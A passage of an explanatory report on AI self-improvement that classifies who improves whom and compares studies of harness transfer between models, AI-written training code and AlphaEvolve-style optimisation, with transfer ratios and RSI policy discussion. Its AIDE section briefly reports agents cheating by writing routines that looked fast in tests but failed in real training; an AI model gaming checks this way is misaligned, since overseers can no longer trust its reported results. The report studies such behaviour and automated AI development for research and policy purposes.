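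In cases 4 and 5, it isn't obvious who the improver is. Someone at company B decided to install the harness, or chose which questions to put to company A's model and how to train on the answers. Under the successor definition, the improvers are people, because people designed B's new model. The question matters much less under the process definition, at least as Genewein and colleagues read it.

Company A gains nothing from either transfer at first. That could change if B's improved model helped B's researchers discover a better training method and B published it in a paper. The gain would then return to A through the paper, and the process definition would cover A's own research effort as well as the field's.

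### Similar work with different verdicts

Two projects from 2026 show how much the classification can depend on details of the set-up. In both, an agent rewrites a harness using evidence from earlier failures, an automatic test scores the result, and no model's weights change.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave the editing job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6. Their program keeps a folder of the code, scores and full execution records of every harness tried so far, and Claude Code searches it before writing the next candidate. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses. In one experiment, the recipient was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which had to sort texts into categories. It averaged 48.6% accuracy with Claude Code's harness, compared with 40.9% with the best existing harness.

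This is case 2. GPT-OSS-120B gets better at sorting texts but never helps to write a harness. Claude Code's own harness stays the same throughout the search, though Claude Code has more records to read in each round. Those records matter. When Lee and colleagues gave it only code and scores, the median candidate's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 34.6%. But the records are about the recipient, and the way Claude Code uses them doesn't change.

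Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each agent edit its own harness instead. The process has three stages:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and a fixed evaluation system groups its failures by cause.
2. The same model, running in its current harness, proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause of failure.
3. The system tests each edit on those tasks and on a second set whose failures the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if at least one of the two scores rises and neither falls.

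The accepted edits become part of the harness the model uses to propose further edits. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the pass rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. One edit added an instruction to create the required output file as early as possible. Another added an instruction to stop after 50 tool calls, summarise the findings and take the smallest remaining step. Pass rates rose for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The second set of tasks isn't a fully independent check because the system also used it to select edits.

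This is case 1, because the model proposes its next edits from inside the harness it has just changed, so the gain returns to the improver. Self-Harness also meets the strict definition if those later proposals are better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure that. The 50-call rule, for example, might keep the model from getting stuck when it works on its own harness, or it might make no difference there. Han and colleagues' test for a verified improver gain would show whether the proposals improved, by having the model propose edits for the same failures from its first harness and from its last.

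Zhang and colleagues describe Meta-Harness as a stronger outside agent that helps a weaker one. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but in another experiment Opus 4.6, running inside Claude Code, wrote a harness for Opus 4.6 to use elsewhere. Because the model was the same on both sides, relative strength can't settle how to classify that case. If the self is the model, Opus improved its own harness, but if the self is the whole agent, including its harness, one agent improved another.

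On the benchmark's leaderboard, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code. In the new harness it scored 76.4%, so by this measure the improver had built an agent better than itself. Most of that difference came from human work, because the search started from hand-built harnesses, one of which already scored 74.7%. Lee and colleagues also searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. If they had then used Opus in the new harness to propose the next one, the gain would have returned to the improver, and case 2 would have become case 1.

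### What existing schemes record

Researchers have proposed several ways to sort this work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, classify 1,250 papers along two axes. The first is what improves:

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| The system's behaviour in deployment, including its harness | 393 |
| The model, through training on data, rewards or other signals it generates | 340 |
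| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who checks the improvements. A person may review each change, automatic tests may check changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may do all the checking itself.

This scheme doesn't record whether the system that makes an improvement is also the one that receives it. The closest is the second axis, which concerns who approves a change rather than who makes it. Meta-Harness and Self-Harness would therefore share a cell, since both change a harness and rely on automatic tests. Chen and colleagues say their axes leave out whether the system is still pursuing the right goal and how a single system develops over time, but they don't list the improver's identity among the omissions. They write that improvement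 in automated AI research "compounds across systems, not within one", but this describes the whole category and doesn't identify the systems involved in any particular paper.

The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside test, and open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers it covers describe bounded self-refinement. The distinction is useful for judging how ambitious a system is, but it doesn't separate a model that changes the criteria for its own improvement from one that changes the criteria for another model's.

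*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in October 2026) introduces a taxonomy of "RSI-relevant activity". RAND's summary doesn't list the categories, so it's unclear whether they separate the system making an improvement from the system receiving it. Sarma and colleagues also point to three figures that AI companies and hardware makers don't systematically report: how much of their research AI carries out, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

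The figure for ideas would partly answer the question of who made the change, but it wouldn't show which AI had the ideas. A company that got them all from a competitor's model would report the same number as one that got them all from its own model.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, label each system they compare as "same-model" if the agent's own model edits its harness, or "external coder" if a separate coding agent does. They treat this mainly as an engineering choice. A capable coding model can repair its own harness, which avoids running a second model, while a small model or one built for robotics needs a separate coding agent.

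Most of the systems Shah and Kathrotia list have an external coder, including Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement and Dream-RSI, so a system can have RSI in its name even when a separate agent does the editing. They also separate edits to the harness that does the tasks from edits to the program that looks for improvements, which helps determine whether the recipient becomes a better improver. Their scheme has no entry for a return path. It also gives each system only one label, so Meta-Harness appears as "external coder" even though one experiment used Opus 4.6 both to edit the harness and to run in it.

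### Does the label matter?

People who want to know how fast AI will advance need to know whether gains compound, and a gain that passes through a competitor's model can compound just as well as one that stays within a developer's own models. For this purpose, the argument over what counts as self-improvement is a distraction. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam asks whether even fully autonomous RSI would cause runaway progress. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Deciding whether case 3 is really self-improvement would not settle this large disagreement.

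The label matters more for people who write rules, because a rule has to specify what it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which works on oversight of such systems, describes RSI as an AI system improving "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code" and then using the improved version to make further improvements. A finished model's training is usually over, so it can usefully improve only another model's training process. Read literally, the definition excludes case 3. Yet the institute says RSI is emerging at companies where AI automates parts of its own development, which is mostly case 3. The definition makes sense only if "its own" refers to a lineage of models or a company, and a rule based on it would have to specify which.

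Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, proposes a different distinction, between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as when people used iron tools to make more and better iron. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. The author supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but opposes banning weak recursion, partly because AI companies also need AI to monitor agents and do safety research.

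This line depends on who does the work, which makes it close to the successor definition. A law that used it would need careful wording. If it only prohibited an AI from developing "its successor", a company with two models could have each build the other's replacement. Neither model would be building its own successor, even though no people would be involved.

The essay also discusses a METR study, which found that as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The author suspects that people did most of the specifying and takes this as a sign of weak recursion. But in the sentence Hyperdimensional quotes, "well-specified" describes the tasks on which the models improved. People could have written all those tasks even if AI had done all the research, so the phrase is poor evidence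 either way.

Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As quoted, this wording covers acceleration by any AI, including a competitor's model used by Anthropic's engineers, so it does not require a definition of "self". Like OpenAI's Critical threshold, it does not specify whose progress counts.

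Forecasters therefore don't need the label, while regulators would do better to replace the word "self" with a description of the improver and the recipient. For example, a rule could apply whenever AI does most of the work of developing a model above a certain capability level, regardless of which company trained the AI or the model.

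## What happens when an improved harness is given to a different model

Case 4, in which one company runs a harness developed with another company's model, is the easiest of the five cases to test because harnesses are easy to copy. In the standard experiment, researchers improve a harness while one model, the source, runs inside it. They then freeze the harness, put a different model into it, and check whether that model does better than it did in its original harness.

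Measuring transfer takes four scores, one for each model in the old harness and one for each in the new. The source is the model the new harness was developed with, and the recipient is the other model. The transfer ratio is the recipient's gain divided by the source's gain. If the source rises from 60% to 70% and the recipient from 40% to 45%, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 0 means the new harness helped the source but barely helped the recipient, and a ratio of 1 means both gained equally.

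### A ratio above 1, and how much to trust it

In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a harness with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their program started from an almost bare harness and ran for ten rounds. In each round it ran the model on a set of practice tasks, assigned each failure to one of six parts of the harness, such as its tools or its memory, and edited the harness accordingly. It also stored lessons from these runs that the finished harness uses on new tasks.

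They then tested the harness on 18 tasks that the program had not practised on, first with the source model and then, without further changes, with six other models.

| Model | Original score | Score with MemoHarness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (source) | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.084 |
| GLM-5 | 0.500 | 0.733 | 0.233 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.444 | 0.528 | 0.084 |
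| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.611 | 0.694 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.038 |

Huang and colleagues report that the other models gained 0.098 on average, compared with 0.084 for the source model, which the harness was developed with. That makes the transfer ratio about 1.17. However, in their own scores the six recipients gained 0.100 on average, for a ratio of 1.19, and the average is 0.098 only if it includes the source. Both ratios mean that the harness helped the other models more, on average, than it helped the source.

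That correction matters less than whether GLM-5 is included. Without GLM-5, the average gain is 0.074 and the ratio falls to 0.88, so one model determines whether the ratio is above or below 1. The test also has only 18 tasks, each worth 0.056, so the difference between the source's gain and the recipients' average gain is less than a third of a task.

A low starting score can also inflate the ratio. GPT-5.3-Codex started at 0.722 and could gain at most 0.278, while the recipients started at 0.486 on average and could gain 0.514. The new harness removed about 30% of the source's failures (0.084/0.278) but only about 20% of the recipients' (0.100/0.514). Measured by the share of failures removed, the ratio is about 0.65. This measure isn't obviously better, because the tasks that a strong model still fails may be the hardest to fix. But a ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the harness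 suits the recipients better than it suits the source.

A poor original harness has a similar effect. Suppose a model's old harness cuts off long error messages before the line that shows the fault. Almost any competent replacement would fix this and produce a large gain, whichever model it was developed with.

### Transfer in both directions and across families

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested transfer in both directions between two model families. In it, an agent edits its own code using records of earlier editing sessions, and the edited agent carries out the next session. Two lineages of agents run side by side and read each other's records. One looks for missing capabilities, and the other tries to get better at changing its plans when something goes wrong. Other systems, such as the Mendel Gödel Machine, also pool experience from several agents, but SelfSearch takes that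 experience from the editing sessions and uses no benchmark scores.

Yang and his co-authors ran one search with GPT-5.6 Sol and another with DeepSeek V4 Pro, each for ten generations. They then had a cheaper model from each family run the resulting agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software bugs. Converted from percentages, the numbers of tasks solved were:

| Model running the agent | Original agent | Two agents developed with GPT | Two agents developed with DeepSeek |
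|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 93 and 90 | 95 and 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 | 100 and 102 | 104 and 104 |

Most transfer experiments compare the new harness only with the recipient's original one. This design also compares it with agents developed in the recipient's own family. Luna did slightly better with the agents developed with DeepSeek than with those developed with GPT, its own family. The differences are only two tasks, from one search per family, but they don't suggest that an agent has to come from the recipient's family to be useful.

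They also show how unstable a transfer ratio can be. The agents developed with GPT helped Luna solve only 1.5 more tasks on average and DeepSeek V4 Flash solve 3 more, a ratio of 2. One of these agents brought Luna no gain, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an improved harness produced larger gains when given to models from other families than to another model from the same family. Their method, AHE, has an agent study failures, edit the harness, and predict which tasks each edit will fix. If the next round's results contradict the prediction, the program can undo the edit. Over ten rounds, the score of GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

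With the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 percentage points, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 5.1. GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points at each of its medium and extra-high settings, so "within one family" means the same model given less or more time to reason.

Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the procedures built into the harness, while stronger models can work them out themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini had the lowest starting score of the three, 36.5%, and gained the least.

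In most of this work, researchers develop a harness on tasks from the benchmark they later test it on. In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead built practice tasks from outside sources and screened out any that closely resembled the benchmarks. They improved five parts of a harness separately and then combined them. The Terminal-Bench 2 score of the source model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. MiniMax-2.5 gained 3.4 points, and GLM-5.2 gained 2.2, which is six more successes in 267 attempts. MiniMax-2.5 started lower than the source model and still gained less, so a lower starting score doesn't guarantee a larger gain.

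The results give these ratios, with gains in percentage points:

| Method | Source | Recipients | Source's gain | Recipients' average gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | 8.4 | 10.0 | 1.19 |
| AHE | GPT-5.4, high | Three models from other families | 7.3 | 7.2 | 0.98 |
| AHE | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, medium and extra-high | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
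| ModularRSI | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-2.5 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.58 |
| SelfSearch | DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| SelfSearch | GPT | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The average gain is positive in every row, which would be surprising if these harnesses worked only for their source models. The ratios vary too much, and come from too few tasks, to establish a typical value.

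### Why gains may not carry over

AHE's results suggest that some of what passes between models is knowledge of the benchmark. The new harness improved other models' scores, but Lin and colleagues tested those models on the same 89 tasks they had used to develop it, so lessons about those tasks could help any model. When they kept GPT-5.4 but switched to SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 75.6% of 500 tasks with the new harness and 75.2% with the original. That is a difference of two tasks, although the new harness also used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

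Wu and colleagues reran AHE with their own practice tasks, and its gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was only 2.2 points. They also used a different model and starting harness, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop from 7.3 points. In the same study, two less restricted versions of ModularRSI, which could edit the whole harness at once, made the agent worse than it was at the start.

The benefit of some edits also depends on how long the model takes. AHE's step budget and time limit suited GPT-5.4 at the high reasoning setting. At extra-high, the model reasoned for longer and exceeded the time limit more often, and each overrun counted as a failure. A harness can therefore lose much of its benefit even when the model's weights are unchanged.

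Other fixes address one model's habits. Self-Harness's rule to stop and summarise after 50 tool calls would help a model that tends to wander, but might interrupt one that makes steady progress through long tasks. In the DeepSeek search, but not the GPT search, Yang and colleagues told the agent to check the exact form in which the model would call each new tool, because a model may use even a valid tool unreliably.

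A new harness can change how models rank if it helps some more than others. In the MemoHarness experiment, GLM-5 initially tied with GPT-4.1, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the new harness, it overtook Gemini and Claude and came second only to the source model. The experiment had only 18 tasks, so this could partly be chance, but we would also expect it if the harness happened to fix something that had held GLM-5 back. A company that chooses a model from a benchmark table could pick the wrong one if it plans to use a different harness from the one in the benchmark.

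### From AIDE 0 to AIDE 85

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI (2026), reports the most detailed experiment. Its system has an inner agent and an outer agent. The inner agent receives a program, such as code that trains a model to recognise images, and a way to score it. It edits the program until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The outer agent works the same way, but the program it edits is the inner agent.

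One round goes as follows:

1. The outer agent reads earlier versions of the inner agent, along with their grades, and rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new version works on tasks in machine-learning engineering, algorithm design and harness engineering. It can see a public score for each attempt.
3. The system grades the solutions it submits on private data and averages the results.
4. The new version becomes the one to beat only if its grade is higher than the current best.

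The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Versions are numbered by the step that produced them, so AIDE 0 is the starting agent and AIDE 85 is the final winner. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

The outer agent was always AIDE-human, a harness that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, running Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agent ran Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. The main run is therefore an example of case 2, in which a stronger model edits a weaker model's harness. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. Each inner agent does build on the previous one, but the agent making the improvements doesn't change, so the main run fails the strict definition.

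AIDE 85 differs from AIDE 0 mainly in how it searches and what information it keeps. AIDE 0 always refines its highest-scoring solution. AIDE 85 splits its effort among five strategies, ranging from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have worked well while still trying the others. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and develops it with a different strategy.

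AIDE 0 also pasted the full history of earlier attempts into its prompts. AIDE 85 used a short summary, and added recurring error messages only when at least 15% of attempts had failed with bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than AIDE 0's, depending on the benchmark. On a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

The gains held up on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

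| Benchmark | Model | AIDE 0 | AIDE 47 | AIDE 85 | AIDE-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | Gemini 3 Flash | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

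Two of these tests changed the model as well as the tasks, so they are also transfer experiments. The weather result comes from only three runs on a single task, and AIDE 0's scores varied widely between those runs, so it may be less dramatic than it looks.

The later agents also cheated less, although nobody had selected them for that. In a separate test, the agents wrote fast chip routines, which the researchers inserted into real training programs. A routine counted as a cheat if it looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup during training. Cheats fell from 21 of 38 cases (55%) with AIDE 0 to 12 of 38 (32%) with AIDE 85.

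To test transfer directly, Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE 0 and AIDE 85 with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Flash was the source, so only the other two were new recipients. All three models did better on ALE-Bench with AIDE 85. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE 85, higher than Fable 5's 1796 with AIDE 0. However, 48 of AIDE 0's runs in this experiment stopped early because the prompt had grown too long for the model to read, so part of the gain came from removing an obvious defect.

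The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller. Fable 5, the strongest model there, scored within one standard error of its AIDE 0 result when it used AIDE 85, so it showed no clear benefit. It may already have done well enough that AIDE 85's methods had little to add.

### Which changes travel best

Harness changes are most likely to help a different model when they remove a limit every model faces. All models have a maximum prompt length, and it costs money to have them read text, so AIDE 85's summaries should be useful to almost any model. In SelfSearch, the GPT and DeepSeek searches separately produced tools for searching text and for viewing a chosen range of lines in a file. An early version of the DeepSeek search tool shortened long lines by cutting out the middle, which sometimes removed the text the agent was looking for. A later version centred each excerpt on the match, which would help any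 model that reads code.

Advice in a prompt seems to transfer between models less well than tools do. Lin and colleagues put each part of the AHE harness into the original harness by itself. The new memory raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3, and the middleware (code that controls the agent's run between model calls) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. They conclude that structure transfers and general advice doesn't. But they ran these swaps with the source model, so the results show which parts produced the gain, not which would help a different model.

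Somewhat better evidence comes from two rival methods that mostly add text to the prompt. After learning from Terminal-Bench 2, both did slightly worse than the original harness on SWE-bench Verified and used 11% to 29% more tokens. However, this comparison changed the tasks and kept the same model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build a similar distinction into their method in *Harness Compass*. The method rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or test. New abilities must be executable code, and advice must go in the system prompt or memory. GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and they report that the harness also helped other models. This is consistent with the view that general edits transfer better between models, but the method restricts several things at once, so another part of it may be responsible.

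Numerical settings are probably the least portable part of a harness. A time limit reflects how quickly the source model works, and AIDE 85's 15% threshold reflects how often Gemini 3 Flash wrote faulty code. Some inherited parts have no effect. AIDE 85 includes a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed the choice.

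### Does the recipient become better at improving AI?

Even AIDE's research benchmarks are only partial evidence on this question, because they measure how well an agent improves a program it is given, not how well it improves other agents.

Srikanth and colleagues directly tested whether an improved agent is better at improving other agents, in what they call an ignition test. They used AIDE 47, the best version from the first half of the main run, as the outer agent and compared it with AIDE-human. Each outer agent did three 50-step runs, each starting with AIDE 47 as the agent to be improved. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE 47 as the outer agent and 0.782 with AIDE-human.

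The improved agent served as the improver and kept finding improvements. It got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers consider the test inconclusive. They argue that an improved agent should take over the outer role only if it does that job better than the agent that produced it. The test didn't show that AIDE 47 does, and they didn't run it with AIDE 85.

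AIDE 47 had outscored AIDE-human on all four outside benchmarks, although only barely on FML-Bench. Those scores alone would have suggested that it was also a clearly better improver, but it showed no measurable advantage in that role. With only three runs each, a modest advantage is still possible.

The ignition test may also have been a transfer experiment. The system had selected AIDE 47 for its results with Gemini 3 Flash. If the outer agent still used Claude Opus 4.7, as it had in the main run, then Opus did about as well at improving agents with a harness selected for another company's model as with one that people had built.

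SelfSearch offers more positive evidence, though not about transfer. Yang and colleagues compared the full method, in which each edited agent makes the next edit, with a version in which the original agent made every edit. On average, the full method's final agents solved 2 more tasks out of 120 in the GPT family and 3.5 more in the DeepSeek family. This suggests that the agents got slightly better at editing themselves, as the strict definition requires, but the comparison used only one search per condition. It also didn't test whether an agent developed with DeepSeek would be a better improver if a GPT model ran it.

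A change can also help with further improvement without raising task scores. The GPT search produced a tool for reading the records of earlier editing sessions, and later agents kept refining it. None of them used it on a benchmark task, so it couldn't have raised their scores, even if it helped with the next edit.

These experiments show that harness improvements can be reused with other models. A company could put its own model into AIDE 85 and might well get an agent that writes better optimisation code. But nobody has shown that the agent would also be better at improving agents, and the most direct test so far, in which an earlier version drove only three runs, was inconclusive.

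## Gains passed through training code and training data

Better training code may only make the same model cheaper to produce, while new training data changes what the model learns. Changes to either are harder to test than changes to a harness, because they affect a model only through a training run. A fair comparison requires two runs that differ only in the code or the data, and the second run would be very expensive at frontier scale.

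### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a case in which a company's models sped up the training of their own successors. AlphaEvolve is a system that uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs. It works in a cycle:

1. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way to score it.
2. Two Gemini models suggest changes. Gemini Flash, the faster one, covers a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro contributes deeper ones.
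3. The system runs and scores each new version and stores it in a database.
4. An evolutionary algorithm chooses which stored versions to show the models in the next round.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chips) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work. This made the kernel 23% faster but reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%.

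The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounts for a small part of training. Suppose a training run takes 1,000 hours, so a 1% saving is 10 hours. A kernel that runs 23% faster finishes in 1/1.23, or 81%, of its old time, which saves 19%. If that 19% is 10 hours, the kernel used to take about 53 hours, or roughly 5% of the run. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still last nearly 950 hours.

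A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google but adds very little capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, Google would gain about a fifteenth of a point by putting the whole saving into more training.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers can repeat the process on other kernels, although there is a limit to how much each one can be improved.

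AlphaEvolve also helped train the Gemini models it runs on, so its gains could plausibly return to it. A later version could run on a model that an earlier version had made more efficient to train. But Google DeepMind hasn't shown that this made AlphaEvolve better at improving code, and the effect of a 1% saving in training would probably be too small to detect.

AlphaEvolve has since helped other companies train their models. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. The most likely reason for such a large gain is that Klarna's code had more room for improvement than Google's. Google passed Klarna the use of an improver, which worked on different code for each company, so dividing Klarna's gain by Google's wouldn't give a transfer ratio.

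### Did GPT-5.3-Codex help create itself?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described the new coding model as the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones, so "itself" refers to a short series of versions within one development project.

The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that helped them see how the model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and to find out why the system was failing to reuse stored computations. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

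OpenAI doesn't estimate how long the project would have taken without this help, or how good the model would have been. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor, but on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, it scored 56.8% and its predecessor scored 56.4%. Neither difference isolates Codex's contribution, because the model also drew on research projects that had lasted months or years. Calling Codex's help "instrumental" is a modest claim, because an ordinary debugging tool would also be instrumental if it found a bug that could ruin a training run.

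Anthropic has made a similar claim and offered a rough comparison. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, transcribed a November video in which the company pitched its shares to investors. In the video, co-founder Tom Brown says that supporting a new type of chip once took dozens of engineers months of work. He says Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help, and ported or wrote nearly all the kernels.

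That saves a lot of labour, though Anthropic presumably learned lessons from the earlier projects that made this one easier. It also gives the company a wider choice of chips, which is different from reducing the number it needs. Brown calls a discovery that reduces the number of chips needed a "compute multiplier". He expects Claude to discover such multipliers entirely by itself in the future.

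### When the code trains a different model

Anthropic also tests how well Claude can speed up training code, but that code doesn't train Claude. For each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

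If the original code took 52 minutes, it would take about 17 after Opus 4's changes, 13 after the researcher's and 1 after Mythos Preview's. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Google's 1% is a better guide to what a single improvement can bring once experts have already worked on the code. Anthropic's test is useful for comparing improvers because every model starts from the same code. It shows that Claude became much better at this job within a year, but it doesn't measure how much Claude's own training benefited.

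Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, ran a public experiment of the same type in March 2026. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an agent worked for two days on the training code of a small language model. It could change the code, train the model for a few minutes and keep the change if the model predicted text better. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping.

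Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and they worked there too. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2's quality fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy later reported that a second round cut it to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a public project where people compete to train a similar model quickly. Some of that gain therefore came from other people's published work.

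The larger model was still tiny by current standards, so the experiment shows transfer from one small model to another. Kahn points out that the agent wasn't refining its own training. Karpathy expects frontier labs to use the method anyway, by having agents tune small models and then trying the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. He acknowledges that this will be harder. His training code had 630 lines, and a frontier company's is orders of magnitude longer.

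Some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that search automatically for better model designs and training settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can. Peter Bentley of University College London made a broader version of the criticism, telling Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades. How much a frontier model would gain from the method depends little on whether the method is new.

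### Why small gains may not survive at scale

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In a note on the competition, METR (2026) explains why it is hard to predict which improvements will help large models.

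One of these improvements spread to frontier-scale models. A participant in the speedrun invented Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, which was later used to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But a trick that helps only small models could set a speedrun record without being useful to a frontier company, and a five-minute experiment would show no benefit from a method that helps only in very large runs.

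The official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each alongside a person. METR's reviewer, who classified the records with help from Claude Code, rated all four fairly shallow. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. Many recent human records were no deeper, so four examples can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. The history also omits failed attempts and the compute the agents used.

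Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as supervisor. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, with about $18,000 of compute. However, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

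### A-Evolve-Training

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) experimented directly on a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, so they didn't have to carry results over from a tiny one. Their system, developed at Amazon, post-trained the model for a public competition on logic puzzles. People built the initial training set-up, and AI agents then worked without them for four rounds over several weeks.

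In each round, eight agents started from a copy of the same set-up. One ran it unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent summarised the results. A "meta agent" then rewrote the search instructions for the next round and included a recommended set of training choices. The original set-up never changed, which kept the rounds comparable.

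| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

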